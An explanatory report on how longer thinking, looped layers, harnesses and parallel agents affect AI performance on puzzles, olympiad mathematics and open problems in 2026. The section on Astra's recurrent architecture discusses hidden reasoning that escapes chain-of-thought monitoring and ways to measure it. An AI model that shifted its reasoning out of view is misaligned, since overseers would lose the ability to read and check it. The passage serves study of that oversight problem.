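Puzzles are a good way to measure how long a model can follow known rules without a mistake. According to *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), the Tower of Hanoi tests exact tracking over very long sequences, while Checker Jumping and River Crossing also test whether a model can recognize that a legal move leads to a dead end. A model needs both skills to think through a long series of steps.

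Puzzles leave out much of what makes research hard. The prompt gives every rule, a solution is known to exist if the researchers have checked, and a program can judge each step. Shojaee and colleagues acknowledge that their puzzles cover only a narrow part of reasoning. In the Tower of Hanoi, a simple rule gives the next move, so the solver hardly has to choose what to try. A mathematician working on an open problem has to choose an approach without knowing whether it can work, and may need one good idea rather than thousands of routine steps.

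A model can therefore be weak at one and strong at the other. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) contrasts the Apple result with the gold medals that reasoning models later won at the International Mathematical Olympiad. People show a similar mismatch. In Communications of the ACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, the AI critic Gary Marcus defends the Apple study but concedes that many people also make mistakes with 8 disks. He answers that people invented computers to do such long, tedious work, and a model that can write and run a program can use a computer the same way.

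## Can a model use more thinking than it was trained on?

A reasoning model trains on chains of thought up to a certain length. It has had almost no practice at thinking for longer, and extra tokens past that length may or may not help. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026), an essay for the research institute Forethought, separates these two possibilities into two kinds of scaling. Suppose a model has trained on chains of at most 100,000 tokens. In the first kind, accuracy rises up to 100,000 tokens and then levels off, so a budget of a million or a billion tokens doesn't improve it further. In the second, which Tillman calls compute extrapolation, accuracy keeps rising past 100,000 tokens.

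If gains from longer thinking end at the training length, the developer has already paid for runs of the longest useful length. If they continue past it, the model performs best at thinking budgets that nobody has tried and that may cost too much to try on many tasks. Tillman therefore expects compute extrapolation to make it much harder to test models for dangerous capabilities.

### The training length, the ceiling and the slope

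Tillman uses $N$ as the reference point, chosen so that tasks using at most $N$ account for 99% of all training compute. The single longest task in training would be a poor choice, because a model learns little from one exceptional task.

Tillman's example is a training run in which every task takes $10^{17}$ arithmetic operations except one, which takes $10^{21}$. The long task uses as much compute as 10,000 ordinary ones. In a run with 100,000 ordinary tasks, it would account for 9% of the total compute, so $N$ would be $10^{21}$. The 99% rule excludes the long task only if its share is below 1%, which requires about a million ordinary tasks.

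Two numbers then describe how well a model extrapolates. The ceiling is the multiple of $N$ at which performance stops rising. The slope $p$ compares the gains past $N$ with what the earlier part of the curve predicts. If $f$ is a curve fitted to performance up to $N$, and $P(C)$ is the performance measured at some larger amount of compute $C$, then

$$P(C) = f(N) + p\,\bigl[f(C) - f(N)\bigr]$$

A slope of 1 means that the curve continues as before, and a slope of 0 means that it goes flat. Take an invented model with $N$ at 100,000 tokens, counting tokens in place of compute, which gains 10 points per tenfold increase up to that length:

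| Tokens | Multiple of $N$ | Predicted by $f$ | Measured | Slope $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 | 50% | 50% | – |
| 1 million | 10 | 60% | 56% | 0.6 |
| 10 million | 100 | 70% | 58% | 0.4 |
| 100 million | 1,000 | 80% | 58% | 0.27 |

This model gains nothing after 10 million tokens, so its ceiling is 100. Tillman believes that in many cases the ceiling will be between 1,000 and a million, or there will be no ceiling. Tillman also believes the slope will probably fall as compute goes far past $N$.

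The slope also depends heavily on the choice of $f$. In the earlier example of a benchmark with log-normal thresholds, accuracy rose by 34 points to 84% between 100,000 and 1 million tokens, then by 14 points with the next tenfold increase. If $N$ is 1 million, a straight-line $f$ gives an impossible 118% at 10 million tokens, and $p$ comes out at 0.41. This makes the model look bad at extrapolating, even though it has solved 98% of the problems and has few left to gain from. An S-shaped $f$ avoids this, but fitting one requires guessing how hard the remaining problems are.

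### What outsiders can check

Tillman thinks there is "pretty good evidence" that o1 and DeepSeek-R1 could not use more compute than they had used in training. Tillman says developers began to master this kind of extrapolation only in the year before November 2026, and perhaps only in some domains. Outsiders can't test this properly because developers rarely publish how much compute their training tasks used, and Tillman acknowledges that outsiders mostly can't see the distinction.

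DeepSeek is a partial exception because it published its caps on chain length. Accuracy jumped when its researchers doubled the cap late in training. If the jump was immediate, the model could already use somewhat longer chains than it had trained on, which would put its ceiling a little above 1. But most of its chains were much shorter than the cap, and a jump after one doubling doesn't show what 100 times as many tokens would do.

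The experiments that forced models to continue fit Tillman's view of the early models better. Several versions of R1 gained little or nothing from extra rounds of thinking. However, these were smaller models trained on R1's outputs, and inserting "Wait" differs from giving a model a long task that it continues on its own. There is even less evidence about o1, because OpenAI's plot shows only relative compute on its horizontal axis, so outsiders can't tell where the training length lies.

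Newer models gain from larger token budgets than testers used to allow. AISI and the security firm Irregular each ran private cybersecurity tests on models released up to November 2025, and found that recent ones could productively use 10 to 50 times the usual budgets. Some solved tasks that no model had solved before. On The Last Ones, AISI's simulated network attack, three models were still improving at 100 million tokens.

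However, the tester chooses the usual budget in a test, while $N$ depends on how the model was trained. A model that improves up to 100 million tokens may have trained on tasks of 100,000 tokens and extrapolated a thousandfold, or it may have trained on tasks of 100 million. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from MIRI, an institute that works on AI risk, finds that models from every release period plateau, but that the largest useful token budget grows over time. Either longer training tasks or better extrapolation would produce that pattern. METR suggests that new models reach some scores that earlier ones could hardly have reached at any level of spending, which has the same two possible explanations.

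The longest runs on record probably did go well past $N$, though only the developers know by how much. DeepSeek's training method needs 16 attempts at each problem. At a billion tokens per attempt, the most AISI mentions for one task, a single pass through 10,000 problems would take 160 trillion tokens. Developers seem unlikely to do much training at that length.

### How work could continue past the training length

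A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so in a very long run it can't keep all of its earlier work in view. In AISI's main experiment, the software replaced older text with summaries and capped the reasoning in each call. A run of 10 million tokens was therefore a series of much shorter stretches, each starting from partly finished work. If the model was often trained on stretches of that length, it may never have to work at an unfamiliar length. The run as a whole can keep improving as long as each stretch improves the work.

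Summaries make this difficult because they lose detail. If a summary leaves out a failed approach, the model may try it again, and if it records a guess as a fact, all the later reasoning depends on that guess. Keeping notes in files helps because the model can reread the exact wording, but it still has to predict which details will matter. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored far lower with only its own notes than with its earlier reasoning preserved.

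The model also has to recognise partial progress. Suppose a proof needs five intermediate results, and the model has a 20% chance of getting each one right on each try. If it can tell when a result is right, it can keep that result and move on to the next, and it needs about 25 tries in all. If it can't tell, it has to get all five right in the same attempt, which happens about once in 3,125 attempts. Mistakes in judging progress also limit accuracy. If a tenth of the results it keeps are wrong, all five are right only 59% of the time, and a larger thinking budget doesn't help unless the model goes back and checks.

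This is why Tillman expects higher ceilings in mathematics and cybersecurity, where it is easy to see whether a step has worked, than in fields where progress is hard to recognise. Tillman also expects ceilings and slopes to rise as developers improve how models manage long text and as models get better at judging small differences in quality.

When the first reasoning models appeared, some commenters on the forum LessWrong doubted that chains would stretch this far. One noted that a chain a thousand times longer wouldn't fit in the text a model can read at once, and that nobody knew whether the gains would continue with workarounds. Another thought that solid evidence of nearly unlimited scaling might arrive well before anyone could run chains lasting weeks, because the compute or memory needed might grow very fast with length. Mathematics benchmarks would not have convinced this commenter,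 because a model could write candidate proofs, check each one and discard the failures without planning anything. The commenter would have found it more convincing if a billion tokens did much better than a million on an open-ended test.

The workarounds have worked well on checkable tasks, as the rising curves on The Last Ones show. The doubts about weeks-long chains are less resolved, although agents have since worked on software projects for days. Most of the tokens in these large totals are text the model reread, so even a billion-token run may contain only a few hours of writing. Both The Last Ones and MirrorCode, the source of the billion-token figure, also give a model clear signs of whether its work is succeeding, so neither is the open-ended test the commenter asked for.

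### Recurrent depth: computation without tokens

So far, more thinking has meant writing more tokens, but a model can also do more computation before it writes each one. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains that there is a limit to how far a model can reason in each step of computation, which researchers call its depth.

A model's depth depends mainly on its layers, the stages of computation that the text passes through one after another. In a looped transformer, the same layers run several times before the next token comes out. This is recurrent depth. A model with 32 layers that runs them twice is as deep as an ordinary model with 64. If a model writes $T$ tokens, has $L$ layers and runs them $r$ times per token, the longest possible sequence of layer steps is

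$$T \times L \times r$$

Over 10,000 tokens, a 32-layer model can do 320,000 steps in a row with one pass through its layers per token, or 960,000 with three. A looped model might therefore reach a given accuracy with fewer tokens, which would shift its curve to the left on a plot of accuracy against tokens. Raschka points out that a larger model could have the same effect, so token counts were never an exact way to compare the thinking of different models. If someone can change the number of passes after training, even the same model could think more at the same token count, and a plot against tokens wouldn't show the extra thinking.

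Loops may also help more than this multiplication suggests. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites a study in which 1.3 times as many layers doubled the length of task that a model could complete without writing any reasoning. At that rate, doubling a model's depth would multiply that length by about six. But according to the post, the experiments had several confounding factors, and extra loops will probably help less than extra layers.

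Looped models are also trained with a certain number of loops, and the evidence on whether they can make use of more is mixed. The post includes a research summary written by Claude Fable. The model Huginn was trained with an average of 32 loops per token and still worked at 64. Its training very occasionally used 64 loops, so by Tillman's definition this counts as compute extrapolation only if those cases took up less than 1% of the training compute. Other researchers found that performance became unpredictable past the number of loops used in training. In one set of small models, accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of effective depth, much as it does with tokens. Two later models use fewer loops. Ouro uses four, and Loopie, the largest looped model in the summary, uses two. Fable takes this as a sign that a small number of loops currently makes the best use of compute, but cites no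 direct test on frontier models.

### What OpenAI has said about Astra

On 1 September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique that had improved Astra's performance would also make the model show less of its thinking. Other coverage identified the technique as recurrent depth and described OpenAI's use of it as limited. Raschka objects that running layers again doesn't by itself hide written reasoning. On this view, the most plausible explanation is that a model that runs its layers more times can write out less reasoning.

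Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, complained of "confused reporting" and replied that the depth of computation in the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". This limits how deep Astra can be, but Pachocki neither confirmed nor denied that Astra loops its layers, and he gave no number of loops. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* guesses three or four loops, on the assumption that a single pass through Astra is somewhat shallower than GPT-4. Fortune (2026), however, treats Astra's use of looped transformers as fact.

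If Pachocki's figure describes the model as people use it, 10,000 tokens from Astra allow at most about twice as many steps in a row as 10,000 from GPT-4, so the token count is still a usable rough guide. It would be a mistake to attribute Astra's low token use to loops, because o3 and GPT-5 had already greatly reduced token use and nobody has tied those reductions to loops.

Pachocki's figure does not show what Astra could do with more loops. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, said the figure was consistent with OpenAI having set the number of loops low and being able to raise it easily, perhaps after a little extra training. Several of the experts who spoke to Fortune worried less about Astra than that other companies might follow its example and take the technique much further. Their main concern was that people would no longer be able to monitor models by reading their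 reasoning.

Limiting depth per token may not be enough to prevent long hidden reasoning in every design. In an ordinary transformer, results from later layers can get back to earlier ones only through the written tokens. Some looped designs let the early passes on a new token read the results of late passes on previous tokens, so hidden reasoning could continue through a whole answer even with few loops per token. Redwood Research has proposed a way to calculate "opaque serial depth", a measure of how much step-by-step computation a model can do without putting it into words, and wants companies to share such information about their models. Without that information, a curve of accuracy against tokens accounts only for the thinking that the model writes down.

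## What did hours of thinking add on olympiad and set research problems in mathematics?

The people who set olympiad problems already know the solutions, as do those who set the research problems in a project called First Proof. Every entrant faces the same fixed list of problems, so failures count as well as successes. This makes the results more informative than a collection of solved problems, but most of them combine the effects of longer thinking, better training and parallel attempts.

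### The 2025 olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is the leading mathematics contest for high-school students. On each of two days, contestants have four and a half hours to write full proofs for three problems. Each proof earns up to 7 points, for a maximum total of 42. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced that their AI systems had scored 35. According to Reuters' *Google clinches milestone gold at global math competition* (2025), this was the first time AI systems had reached the gold-medal threshold.

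OpenAI used an unreleased general-purpose reasoning model. Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025) reports that the model worked for two sessions of four and a half hours, without internet access or mathematical software, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. OpenAI wasn't an official entrant, so it hired three former medallists to grade the proofs. The IMO's own graders marked the proofs by DeepMind's model, a version of Gemini called Deep Think. Willison notes in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that both models solved the first five problems and failed the sixth. Twenty-six of the 630 students did better.

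DeepMind's entry the year before took much longer and did worse. It solved four of the six problems in two to three days of computation, according to Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition*. Running time is therefore a poor guide to results when comparing different systems.

*MathArena* (2025), a benchmark that tests models on new competitions, reports that the best public model scored slightly less than 40% on the 2025 problems, against 83% for the two private models from OpenAI and DeepMind. Longer thinking probably explains part of that gap, but the private models had also been trained differently.

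### From minutes to hours

Sheryl Hsu, one of the three researchers on OpenAI's team, told Scientific American that they increased the model's thinking time to hours towards the end of the project, which gave "surprising gains". The earlier thinking time is less clear. Hsu compared the work with problems that take a person a few minutes. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, the interviewer describes a move from a tenth of a minute to about 100 minutes within a year.

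At 100 tokens a second, one chain of thought would grow a thousandfold, from 600 tokens to 600,000, and a full session would leave room for 1.6 million. But the comparison is between different models, so it doesn't show how much accuracy a given model gains by thinking longer.

The system also worked on more than one line of thought at a time. Noam Brown, another member of the team, told Sequoia Capital that they had scaled up parallel compute, with a "multi-agent component", but he wouldn't describe the techniques. OpenAI also didn't disclose the cost per problem, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*. Longer chains of thought, parallel work and new training all contributed to the score of 35, but how much each contributed is unknown.

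To measure how much longer thinking helped, we would need the same model's scores at several times, such as ten minutes, one hour and four and a half hours. Neither company published these, so each result gives only one point on a curve. Brown said that running tests with an hour and a half of thinking was "no big deal", so a curve up to that length should have been practical. He expects testing to become a serious obstacle for much longer runs, because a model that thinks for 1,500 hours takes 1,500 hours to test. An olympiad curve would also be coarse, since each problem is worth a sixth of the marks.

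Problem 6 is the best evidence of the limits of extra time. Hsu said the team "threw a lot of compute" at it, and the model eventually responded that it had no answer. Alex Wei, who led the work, thinks hard combinatorics problems like this one often need a leap of insight, and that the model was better at problems that break into many smaller steps. If so, more hours help much less when the model hasn't found the right idea. The model did at least detect its own failure. Brown had been sending a Stanford professor's research problem to each new reasoning model, and this was the first to respond that it couldn't solve the problem.

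### One chain was enough in 2026

Several models scored full marks on the 2026 olympiad. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reports 42 points for dots-note-3.0, a model from the Chinese social media company RedNote. Huawei also announced a perfect score, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. The companies received the problems after the students had finished and had to submit answers by a deadline.

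Anthropic's test of Claude Opus 5 gives more information about how much thinking the problems now require. The model wrote four independent solutions to each problem without tools, each capped at 256,000 output tokens. A panel of three AI models judged all 24 solutions correct. Human experts then graded one solution per problem, chosen in advance, and gave each full marks.

At 100 tokens a second, 256,000 tokens take 43 minutes, about half the 90 minutes a student has per problem. Anthropic didn't pick the best of several attempts, so each success came from a single chain of thought of moderate length. For one of the 24 solutions, the first attempt used up its tokens, and a rerun at a lower effort setting, which made the model think less, produced a proof within the cap.

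The 2026 exam had different problems, but easier ones are unlikely to explain the improvement. The score needed for a gold medal fell from 35 to 29, which suggests that students found the 2026 exam harder. Better training evidently replaced much of the thinking time that OpenAI's model had needed a year earlier, or at least the parallel work that went with it.

Cheaper models can also reach gold, though less convincingly. In Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* (2026), the maker of a coding agent reports these results from a test of eight models:

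| Model | Score | Price |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 | $3.23 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 41 | $17.20 |
| Kimi K3 | 35 | $5.13 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 30 | $0.12 |

DeepSeek's model fully solved only three problems and got its other nine points from partial credit. Cline kept the best of several attempts at each problem, which matters a lot for DeepSeek's model because it passed the gold threshold by one point. Cline's prices also don't include the other attempts. Scores vary between tests, too. An American investor gave Kimi K3 the same six problems and reported 42 points, one whole problem (7 points) more than in Cline's test, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. ШІ вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026).

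### First Proof's first round

Olympiad problems are designed to be solved in an hour or two. First Proof uses problems that mathematicians encountered in their own research and had solved but not published. In February 2026, its organisers posted ten and gave everyone a week to solve them. The organisers also tried public models, including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think. The models confidently offered proofs for all ten, but only two were correct, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* (2026).

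OpenAI attempted all ten problems with a model that it was still training. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), published six days after the attempts, OpenAI judged that at least five of its proofs were likely to be correct. It had also thought its proof for problem 2 was probably right, but withdrew that claim after the organisers and other mathematicians examined the proof.

The researchers sometimes suggested that the model return to strategies that had looked promising. They asked it to expand some proofs after experts had commented, passed work between it and ChatGPT, and for some problems chose the best of a few attempts. The rules didn't allow human mathematical input, and this help makes it hard to say how many problems the model solved alone.

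The order in which the model solved the problems suggests that training mattered more than thinking time. It solved two at the start. As its training continued over the following days, it solved at least three more, including problem 6 and, two days later, problem 4. OpenAI wanted a model that can think for many hours and remain confident in its conclusions, but it didn't say how long the model spent on any of these proofs.

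### What a larger budget bought

First Proof ran its second round of tests itself. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, gave four systems ten new problems and up to 24 hours, with no human help. About 30 mathematicians graded the anonymised proofs. A proof passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

One of the systems was OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, which got one prompt per problem at its highest effort setting. Two others were harnesses built mainly on the same model. A harness is software that calls a model many times, for example to draft a proof, check it and try again. This makes the round the closest thing to a measurement of how much extra work helps, although it compares methods rather than time limits.

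| Problem | GPT-5.5 Pro alone | UCLA's harness | ProofCouncil |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Computability | Pass, $13 | Pass, $189 | Pass, $49 |
| 2. Discrete geometry | Pass, $12 | Pass, $562 | Pass, $86 |
| 3. Probability | Fail, $16 | Fail, $637 | Pass, $712 |
| 4. Metric geometry | Fail, $10 | Fail, $208 | Fail, $951 |
| 5. Random processes | Fail, $11 | Fail, $642 | Pass, $313 |
| 6. Lattices | Pass, $11 | Pass, $218 | No answer |
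| 7. Topology | Pass, $13 | Pass, $480 | Pass, $44 |
| 8. Matroids | Fail, $14 | Fail, $757 | Fail, $321 |
| 9. Combinatorics | Pass, $8 | Pass, $516 | Pass, $36 |
| 10. Operator algebras | Fail, $8 | Fail, $589 | Fail, $673 |
| Output tokens, without input | 0.47 million | 20.1 million | 18.9 million |

UCLA's harness cost 41 times as much as the model alone and passed the same five problems. ProofCouncil, from a team led by researchers at ETH Zurich, lost problem 6 to a technical fault. On the other nine problems, it passed six and the model alone passed four. It cost 30 times as much on those nine, so the gain was about 15 percentage points per tenfold increase in spending. One pass more or less would change that figure by 7 or 8 points, and each system had only one try, so some of the difference may be luck.

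More work can produce a proof that a single query misses, but it doesn't always. Only $215 of ProofCouncil's cost went on the four problems that the model could solve alone. The other $2,970 went on five harder problems and produced two more passes. One of these proofs, for problem 5, took a different route from the human one and established a somewhat stronger intermediate result. The most expensive attempt, at problem 4, cost nearly $1,000 and made some progress but produced nothing usable.

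These gains came from more than longer thinking. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that ProofCouncil's main model could consult a "council" of other models, including Claude and Gemini, when it was stuck. It also describes GPT-5.5 Pro as several models working together. When the problems' authors tried ordinary GPT-5.5 and other models with a 30-minute limit, none solved any of the ten problems. GPT-5.5 Pro then solved five, averaging 39 minutes on the nine problems with recorded times. The extra nine minutes are unlikely to explain the five solutions, and Pro was a different system.

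GPT-5.5 Pro produced only about 19 output tokens a second on those nine problems, so a long running time doesn't necessarily mean that a model wrote many tokens. The low rate could reflect work by other models that the token count leaves out, or just a slow server.

The time people had needed also didn't predict which problems would be hard for the models. Two mathematicians had spent four to five months on the project that Problem 6 came from, though they were also proving other results. GPT-5.5 Pro solved it with about 60,000 output tokens. Problem 4 had taken its author about two weeks, working on it a third of the time, and every system failed. GPT-5.5 Pro's attempted proof cited a theorem that doesn't exist. Abouzaid and colleagues note that the systems often worked through routine steps in great detail and then passed over the hardest one, so a long proof wasn't a sign that the model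 had dealt with the main difficulty.

The third round, in October 2026, used ten new problems and deducted marks for wrong answers to encourage systems to admit failure. First Proof (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, queried once per problem, got seven right for $36. ProofCouncil, now built on Astra and several other models, got nine right for $1,888. It therefore got two more problems right for 52 times the cost, a gain of about 12 percentage points per tenfold increase in spending, which is close to the figure from June.

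Using a newer model was again a much cheaper way to improve. Astra alone solved two more problems than GPT-5.5 Pro had in June, at less than a third of the cost, although the problems were different. A harness built on Kimi K3, the model that scored at least 35 on the olympiad, cost about $2,000 to run, and every proof it submitted contained major errors.

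## What do the open mathematical problems solved in 2026 show about longer runs?

In 2026, AI models solved hundreds of open mathematical problems. Many of the successful runs used one agent, probably for hours rather than days, and one run used about 10,000 agents for 88 hours. These results are good evidence that models can do research-level mathematics, but weaker evidence that they succeeded because they thought longer. To judge that, we need to know how often the same model solves the same problem with less thinking, and how many other problems it failed to solve. OpenAI has measured the success rate with less thinking for a single problem.

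### One problem at several lengths of thinking

In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős posed the unit-distance problem, which is to find how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives a little more than $n$ pairs. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, so that the maximum is $n^{1+o(1)}$, where $o(1)$ shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that an unreleased general-purpose model had disproved this. The model found arrangements with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs for infinitely many values of $n$, where $\delta$ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin has shown that $\delta$ can be 0.014.

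After verifying the proof, OpenAI measured how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of test-time compute, and found that the success rate rose with more compute. In the OpenAI Podcast's *How a reasoning model cracked an 80-year-old math problem*, a team member says that the model gets "almost 50% correct" when it has a lot of time. In *On LLM Math Capabilities*, Rybin (2026) interprets the increase as the effect of repeatedly doubling the number of reasoning tokens, and finds that longer reasoning raises the success rate faster than parallel attempts do.

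Rybin's comparison is more informative than the 50%, because a longer chain can beat separate attempts with the same total number of tokens only if its later steps use the earlier ones. So if the comparison is right, serial thinking helped on this problem in a way that repeated guessing could not.

The curve probably measures reasoning much more than tool use. The model had the ordinary ChatGPT tools, including web search and Python, but no software guided it through proof strategies. One of the researchers thinks it didn't write any code, and says that the first thing it did on the web was look up "unit" in a dictionary.

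However, OpenAI plotted the curve for this problem because a model had already solved it. New runs give a fair estimate of the success rate on this problem, but they are weak evidence about open problems in general. On a problem the model can't solve however long it thinks, the curve would stay at zero. If a very expensive increase in thinking raised a model's success rate from zero to 50% on one problem in a hundred and left the others unsolved, its average success rate would rise by only half a percentage point.

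Knowing the answer also makes a model's work easier to check. When the disproof first appeared, one of OpenAI's mathematicians called it definitely wrong, then gave it a 50% chance of being right, and needed about a day to become more convinced. Someone running a model on an unsolved problem has to check the wrong proofs as well.

Rybin also estimates how long the model thought. OpenAI released a summary of the model's reasoning that runs to about 120 pages. Rybin guesses that the full reasoning was 20 times as long, which would make it 2,400 pages, or at most 1 to 2 million tokens. At 100 tokens a second, the model would have taken three to six hours to write it. Rybin puts the cost at no more than $100 at the highest price they know of for an ordinary model, or $540 at the price of GPT-5.5 Pro. The length and cost estimates change in proportion to the guessed factor of 20. The finished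 proof is 18 pages long, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, so by Rybin's guess the model wrote about 130 pages of reasoning for every page of proof.

### What the announced costs cover

The other announcements give a cost or a running time, but not a success rate at several budgets:

| Results | Agents per problem | Reported time or compute | Spending per success |
|---|---|---|---|
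| Unit distance, May | 1 | 1–2 million tokens (estimate) | $540 or less (estimate) |
| Ten problems, August | – | – | About $200 |
| Navier–Stokes, September | About 10,000 | 88 hours | Millions of dollars |
| 372 results, October | 1 for almost all | 3 hours of ChatGPT Pro compute | $100–$1,000 (estimate) |

The August results came from an early version of GPT-6 Astra and included new bounds on how densely spheres can be packed and a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture in operator algebras. OpenAI's statement, which thezvi quotes in full in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, gives $2,000 as the total cost of the tokens "needed to find solutions to these problems", or $200 for each of the ten. Willison (2026) took the $2,000 to be the cost of each problem. OpenAI used the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra later cost about twice as much, so the same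 tokens would cost about $400 per problem at its prices.

Read literally, the $2,000 leaves out the problems that the model failed to solve. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) calls its ten results "a selection", and Noam Brown confirmed that the company had tried other major problems without success, though it hadn't spent much on each one. theHigherGeometer (2026), a poster on the mathematics forum Mathstodon, passed on an unconfirmed rumour that the team had tried about 500 problems. If that is true and a failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, about $200, the whole project cost $100,000. That is $10,000 per result, or 50 times the cost of the run that found it. The real figure could be higher, because a failed run usually continues until it reaches its limit.

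In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in finite time, settling a question open for roughly 90 years. *Openai Uses 10,000 Agents to Pursue Navier-Stokes Proof* (Cole, 2026) reports that the search took 88 hours and that the system then spent 17 hours putting the proof into a form a computer could check. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours add up to 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years of work by a single agent.

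The 100 years of thinking is a total across all the agents, each of which ran for at most 88 hours. At 100 tokens a second, one agent can write at most 32 million tokens in that time. The proof may depend on a line of work that lasted most of the 88 hours if the agents passed results to one another, but the successful line may have been much shorter if they mostly worked separately. ClawBeat's *OpenAI's secret model settles a $1M math problem* (2026) puts the compute cost in the millions of dollars, or hundreds of dollars per agent. Spending per agent was therefore similar to the cost of a single run in the other rows of the table, and the total was much larger because there were so many agents.

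It is also unclear how much of the thinking took place in those 88 hours. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge have suggested that their earlier work, parts of which had gone into OpenAI's coding tool, may have influenced the result. OpenAI denies having seen that work, as Live Science reported in September.

In a run of similar length in November, the startup Physical Superintelligence used an unreleased Anthropic model to prove the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-standing problem about the limits of quantum computers. The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) reports that the startup's system found the proof on the third day. No line of thought in that run can have lasted longer than 72 hours, however many agents took part.

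A system that solves a problem on the third day may have needed three days of continuous thought, or it may have started over every few hours and succeeded on a later attempt. To tell which, we would need to know how much of the final proof came from work done on the first two days.

### Why the October release is easier to interpret

On 6 October, OpenAI released 372 results on open problems, and this time it also published how many problems it had tried. The total was about 4,000, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026), so the model produced a result on about 9% of them.

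*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI describes 63% of the results as full solutions and another 27% as solutions to special cases. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems tried. For 42% of the results, there is a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14.

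Most announcements don't give this denominator. Without it, we can't distinguish a model that solves one problem in ten from a model that solves one in a thousand but has tried a hundred times as many. Someone planning to use a model on a particular problem would want to know which kind they had. Even so, a count of problems doesn't show how many times the model tried each one, and the 4,000 problems that OpenAI chose may not be typical of open problems.

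The release also comes close to separating the effect of longer thinking from the effect of using more agents. OpenAI said that a single agent produced almost all the results from a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the average result used about as much compute as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. The average result therefore took far less effort than Navier–Stokes.

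However, three hours of Pro compute may amount to more than three hours of thinking by one model. Rybin believes the Pro version runs about 5 to 100 copies of an ordinary model in parallel and combines their work. If it runs ten, three hours of Pro uses as much compute as one model thinking for 30 hours. Leech and colleagues very roughly convert the three hours into 1 to 20 million tokens, which one model would take 3 to 56 hours to write at 100 tokens a second. A typical run therefore probably used more than three hours of one model's thinking, but less than the 88 hours spent on Navier–Stokes.

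The published average also covers only the successful attempts. If the failed attempts used as much compute as the successful ones, OpenAI used about 11 times the published average per result, or 32 hours of Pro compute. At Leech and colleagues' price range, that costs between $1,100 and $11,000 per result.

At least one of the 372 results, the most famous, is an exception to the three-hour average. It is a 199-page proof from the October release about the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are spaced. The proof shows that none of the zeros has a real part above 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis, which AI helped to prove in November, makes the stronger claim that every zero with a real part between 0 and 1 has a real part of exactly 1/2. OpenAI said that the October result did not come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues take that to mean that it used far more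 than three hours of compute.

### A fixed budget on 68 open problems

The October release gives one average for the compute used, so it still doesn't show how success changes with the length of a run. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, comes closer to showing this. It tests models on 65 of Erdős's problems, split into 68 conjectures. Bloom, who runs a website that lists Erdős's problems, chose them from the hardest and most interesting ones that remained open in August 2026. Each of five models had one attempt per conjecture, with up to $300 and 72 hours to prove or disprove it in Lean. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two. The other four, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, resolved none.

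The test software mistakenly charged Astra's tokens at Sol's lower prices, so attempts that should have stopped at $300 continued to about $550. In this set of 68 attempts, Astra had resolved nothing by the time it had spent $200 per conjecture. It had resolved two by $250 and a third by $405, and it resolved no more before the cap. Adamczewski and Bloom exclude the third from the official score. The extra spending from $300 to $550 raised the share resolved from 2.9% to 4.4%, or about 6 percentage points per tenfold increase in spending. One more success in that range would double the slope, and one fewer would reduce it to zero.

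The researchers then made many more attempts with Astra, some with larger budgets and different settings. Across all the attempts, it resolved five conjectures:

| Conjecture | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| #74, colouring infinite graphs | 6 of 6 | $47–$271 | 5–19 hours |
| #126, prime factors of sums | 4 of 4 | $154–$249 | 8–17 hours |
| #1, sets whose subsets have different sums | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 | 27 and 84 hours |
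| #548, trees inside graphs | 1 of 3 | $363 | 20 hours |
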